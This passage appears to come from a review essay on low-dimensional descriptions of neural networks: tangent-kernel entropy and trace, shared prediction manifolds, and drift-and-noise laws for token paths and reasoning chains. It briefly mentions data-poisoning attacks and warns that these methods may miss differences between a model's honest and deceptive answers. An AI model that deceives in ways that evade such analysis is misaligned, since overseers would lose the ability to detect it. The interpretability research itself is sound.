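Tovey and colleagues found that in networks trained on handwritten digits, entropy usually fell at first, while the error dropped sharply. It then stayed low in small networks but rose again in larger ones. They call the fall "information compression" and the rise "structure formation," and they suggest using the rise to define when deep learning begins. Five other systems, including a transformer that labels parts of speech in ancient Greek, showed only the rise.

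The pattern depends on the network's activation function. Deeper ReLU networks started with lower entropy than shallower ones but could end with higher entropy and better test results. Tanh networks didn't show this reversal.

The most interesting forecast comes from a program learning to play the video game Pong. After about 1,000 training episodes, its entropy and trace rose sharply in the episode just before it began to earn positive rewards. But Tovey and colleagues calculated both numbers on game positions that included some from the fully trained program. Nobody could have done this during the original training run, so the method can't yet give advance warning.

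The trace grew throughout most training runs. Tovey and colleagues infer that a new example would change a network more late in training than early on, even if its error were the same both times. They report no direct test of this prediction. If it is correct, it would matter for attacks that slip malicious examples into training data.

### One surface for many networks

Networks with different architectures have different weights, but researchers can still compare their predictions. A network that sorts N images into C classes gives each image C probabilities that sum to one, so its predictions form a point in a space of N(C − 1) dimensions. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 photographs in ten classes, so its space has 450,000 dimensions.

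Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, training algorithm, random seed and other settings. They saved about 151,000 snapshots and measured the distance between the predictions p and q of two snapshots as

d = −(1/N) Σ log Σ √(p(c) q(c)),

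where the inner sum runs over the classes c and the outer one over the images. They then looked for a few coordinates that preserve these distances. Three coordinates captured 76 percent of the structure, by their measure, and 50 captured 98 percent. For ImageNet, a much larger collection, three coordinates captured 84 percent.

Large networks followed nearly the same path as small ones of similar design, but faster. Networks first trained on random labels soon joined the common path too. Architecture separated the paths more than any other setting. Some snapshots lay well off the surface. About 1,500 of these were no more accurate than guessing, though over half of the networks they came from eventually reached zero training error.

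Mao and colleagues also measured each network's progress along the shortest route from uniform guessing to the correct answers. This one number explained 88 percent of the variance in test error. But they calculated it from the network's answers, so it measures how much the network has learned but does not predict what the network will learn next.

The surface may also reveal little about networks. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) later trained linear models on the same images. These models can't fit the data perfectly, but they swept out a similar surface. Coordinates calculated from the linear models alone represented the deep networks almost as well as those calculated from all the models.

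The analysis traces the low dimension mainly to the data. In linear regression, the errors split into independent modes, and after t steps of size α, mode i retains a fraction

(1 − αλ_i)^t

of its initial error. The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the correlations between inputs, and in real images, text and sound they fall off very quickly. Suppose each eigenvalue is 1/e times the one before, starting from 1, with α = 0.5. After 20 steps, the first mode has almost no error left and the second has 2 percent, but the fifth still has 83 percent and the sixth 93 percent. Training has therefore moved the predictions mostly along the first few modes. The number of steps and the size of the initial weights also affect how many dimensions the paths occupy.

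If linear models trace nearly the same surface as deep networks, we can't infer much about which features a network has learned from its position on that surface. The surface is still a good example of a coarse description that stays much the same when architecture and training change, but much of that stability comes from the shared task.

### A token's path through the layers

*Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of path in a language model. One follows a single token's activations from layer to layer, and the other follows the newest token's activations at a fixed layer as the model generates text. Each layer has its own weights, so a law for the first kind of path has to change from layer to layer.

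Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, studied paths through the layers of GPT-2 medium, a model from around 2019 with 355 million parameters. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and recorded the 1,024 activations at the last token after each of the 24 layers. The paths for thousands of chunks formed a tight bundle, which they described by

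x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ(t, τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t, τ).

Here x is the list of activations, and the layer number t serves as time. In the drift term, R(t)ᵀ rotates the activations onto the axes along which the bundle is widest at layer t, Λ stretches each axis by the amount the bundle widens, and R(t + τ) rotates the result to the bundle's orientation at the later layer. The remainder w behaves like Gaussian noise whose variance is proportional to exp(0.18(t + τ)), which means the variance grows by about 20 percent per layer.

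The model computes each layer deterministically, and the noise represents whatever the token's own activations leave out, including the other tokens that attention draws on. In this fit, the noise depends only on the layer being predicted, so a prediction of layer 20 is equally uncertain whether it starts from layer 19 or layer 10. In ordinary diffusion, the prediction from layer 10 would be less certain.

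To see how many dimensions matter, Sarfati and colleagues kept only the widest axes after each layer and compared the model's next-token probabilities with the originals. With 256 axes, the discrepancy was about a tenth of that between unrelated texts. The law is larger than it looks because, by our count, each of its 24 rotations in 1,024 dimensions has about 524,000 free numbers. Together they have 12.6 million, equal to 3.5 percent of the model's parameter count.

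A law of the same form fits Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, with different constants and deviations in the earliest layers. In Mistral and the Llama 3.2 models, it also fails at the final layer. The law does not fit an untrained GPT-2, so it reflects something training creates. But chunks of random tokens follow a path close to that of real text, even though a linear classifier can separate the two. Much of the common path therefore has little to do with what the text means.

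### Testing the drift and the noise

Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, put this kind of equation through a stricter test in August 2026. Quemy used Pythia-160M and gave each token in the vocabulary one average path. The path for "dog," for instance, averages the activations at every position where the next word is "dog," such as "the" in "he walked the dog." This gave 25,268 paths, which Quemy reduced from 768 dimensions to 16. The equation for each step is

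z(ℓ + 1) = z(ℓ) + a(z(ℓ)) + √D(z(ℓ)) ξ,

where z is the position after layer ℓ, a is the drift, D sets the size and shape of the noise, and ξ is a random draw. Both a and D can differ from layer to layer. Quemy fitted them on 80 percent of the tokens and tested them on the rest:

| Assumption | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| The drift is linear | A quadratic drift predicted better at all 12 steps, with a median of 83 percent of the variance explained compared with 69 percent |
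| The noise is the same in every direction and at every position | The noise was correlated between directions and changed with position |
| The drift pushes tokens toward denser regions | Agreement with the density gradient was −0.008, compared with 0.90 in a simulated system where the assumption holds |

The first result needs careful interpretation. Quemy also built an artificial flow that is exactly linear in all 768 dimensions and found that it looked almost as curved as the real one when viewed in only 16. In the full 768 dimensions, only about 3 percent of the average paths' motion was nonlinear, compared with 17 percent for individual occurrences of tokens. Averaging over contexts removes much of what each layer does to a particular sentence, so a linear law can fit the averages well but individual cases much less well.

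Quemy then started held-out tokens at their real initial positions and applied the equation 12 times. Halfway through the network, the simulated tokens were spread only about half as widely as the real ones. This seems to happen because the noise term includes lasting differences between tokens, which the simulation replaces with a new random draw at every step. When each simulated token kept the residuals of one real token, the spread stayed between 0.93 and 1.19 times the real value until the final step. Quemy concludes that the equation can't yet stand in for the model.

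### Chains of reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, applied drift and noise to the second kind of path. They recorded the final layer's activations h at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 chains of reasoning from eight models. Their law is

h(t + 1) = h(t) + V(M_z Vᵀh(t) + b_z) + ε_z,

where V contains 40 directions that hold about half the variance. The label z says which of four regimes the model is in. Each regime has its own drift, given by M_z and b_z, and its own noise ε_z, and a table of probabilities governs the switches between regimes. On held-out chains the law explained 68 percent of the variance in the next state, compared with 51 percent for a single linear law.

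The constants don't carry over well between models. A law fitted to Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems explained 73 percent of the variance for the same model and task, and 65 percent when that model answered general-knowledge questions. On other model families it explained 28 to 48 percent.

Carson and Reisizadeh also say that closure requires changes in the discarded directions to barely affect the drift. This is the separation of scales that Greenspan and colleagues want researchers to measure. Carson and Reisizadeh assume that it holds. Their upper bound on the effect includes a term about half the size of the drift, so it doesn't establish that the effect is small.

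Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, found that activations during reasoning often vary along fewer than ten dimensions, but that the number of dimensions alone didn't reliably predict a model's performance. They then combined three measures: the number of dimensions, how much information the activations' path carries, and how many dimensions the model's vocabulary occupies. The combination had rank correlations above 0.9 with benchmark scores, but they chose it after studying how the first two measures related to performance, so it needs testing on new models.

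### Comparison with features

These variables do best on size and cost, while sparse features say more about individual cases:

| | Entropy and trace | Drift and noise | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers kept | 2 per network | 16 to 256 per state | 16 to 235 active at a time, from dictionaries of up to 30 million |
| Closure | No | Partial, with substantial noise | Partial, and worse over several layers |
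| Best prediction | When a network starts to improve | How a large set of paths spreads out | How an intervention changes one response |
| What survives a change of network | The rise in larger networks | The form of the law, but not its constants | Some features, even between seeds of the dictionary |

Collecting the activations for the reasoning law took about three hours per model, and fitting the law took under two hours on ordinary processors. Researchers also don't have to train a dictionary whose contents depend on a random seed. But a law that fits several models isn't certified in Freeborn's sense until a theory specifies where it should hold. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025), which describes text generation as motion among attractors, acknowledges that its attractors are inferred from the paths and can't be derived from the weights.

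The larger problem for safety is that these methods, like sparse dictionaries, favor whatever varies most, so they can miss a small difference between a model's honest and deceptive answers. *Chaos in reason* notes that attention can amplify small disturbances, so such a difference may grow.

### Adding the meaning afterwards

Supporters can reply that researchers should find a law first and can work out what its variables mean later. Physicists used temperature successfully before they knew that it reflects the motion of molecules.

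What a coarse description based on the tangent kernel can distinguish depends on which quantities the researcher keeps. The kernel's entropy and trace depend only on its eigenvalues, which don't show which examples the network groups together. A network that groups photographs by animal and one that groups them by brightness could have the same entropy and trace, in which case those two numbers couldn't tell the networks apart.

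The kernel's eigenvectors do contain that information. A post on the blog Fruit of Preterition proposes using them to find groups of inputs that the network treats alike. The method turns the kernel into a random walk that is more likely to step between strongly connected examples, so the walk tends to stay within tightly connected groups. The number of eigenvalues close to 1 gives the number of groups. For example, if the eigenvalues are 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.4, there are three groups, because the patterns for the first three eigenvalues last at least 50 steps and the fourth fades after about one. Each eigenvector of the original kernel also has a counterpart among the weights, so a researcher could identify both the inputs in a group and the weights it involves.

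The post warns that a weight may belong to one circuit when the input is a handwritten 3 and to another when it is an 8. Averaging over all inputs would then mix the two circuits. The post proposes grouping the inputs first and analyzing the weights separately for each group. If the circuits are just as mixed after that, averaging was not the cause, and the circuits will be hard to interpret.

The reply works less well for token paths, because interpreting the drift more carefully wouldn't recover information the drift doesn't contain. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that a text's meaning lies in how its path deviates from the common one, and their equation treats that deviation as noise. Quemy's simulation supports this, since restoring the tokens' own residuals largely restored their spread.

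Carson and Reisizadeh had more success when they looked for one particular meaning. They gave two models prompts designed to make them accept misinformation, and asked at each step whether the model believed the false claim. A small network learned to estimate the strength of that belief from the 40 coordinates. With three regimes, their law predicted whether the model would end up accepting the claim with 88 percent accuracy for Llama-2-70B and 85 percent for Gemma-7B. The figures for simpler methods differ between the paper's text and its table, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

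This shows that researchers can add a meaning afterwards, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers designed the prompts to change the belief in question, so that belief probably accounted for much of the variation between chains. The 40 coordinates held 87 percent of the variance here, compared with about half in ordinary reasoning. The researchers also knew which belief to ask about. They suggest meanings for the four regimes in ordinary reasoning too, such as breaking a problem into parts or getting stuck in a loop, but they didn't test those labels in the same way.

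More recent work includes meaning from the start. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), by Sarfati and a team at Goodfire, studies curved surfaces in activation space that represent a model's beliefs, and steers the model along them. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a post that attempts to reproduce the work, describes this geometric approach as generalizing the idea that features are straight directions. A position on such a surface is still a feature, so the two approaches can overlap.
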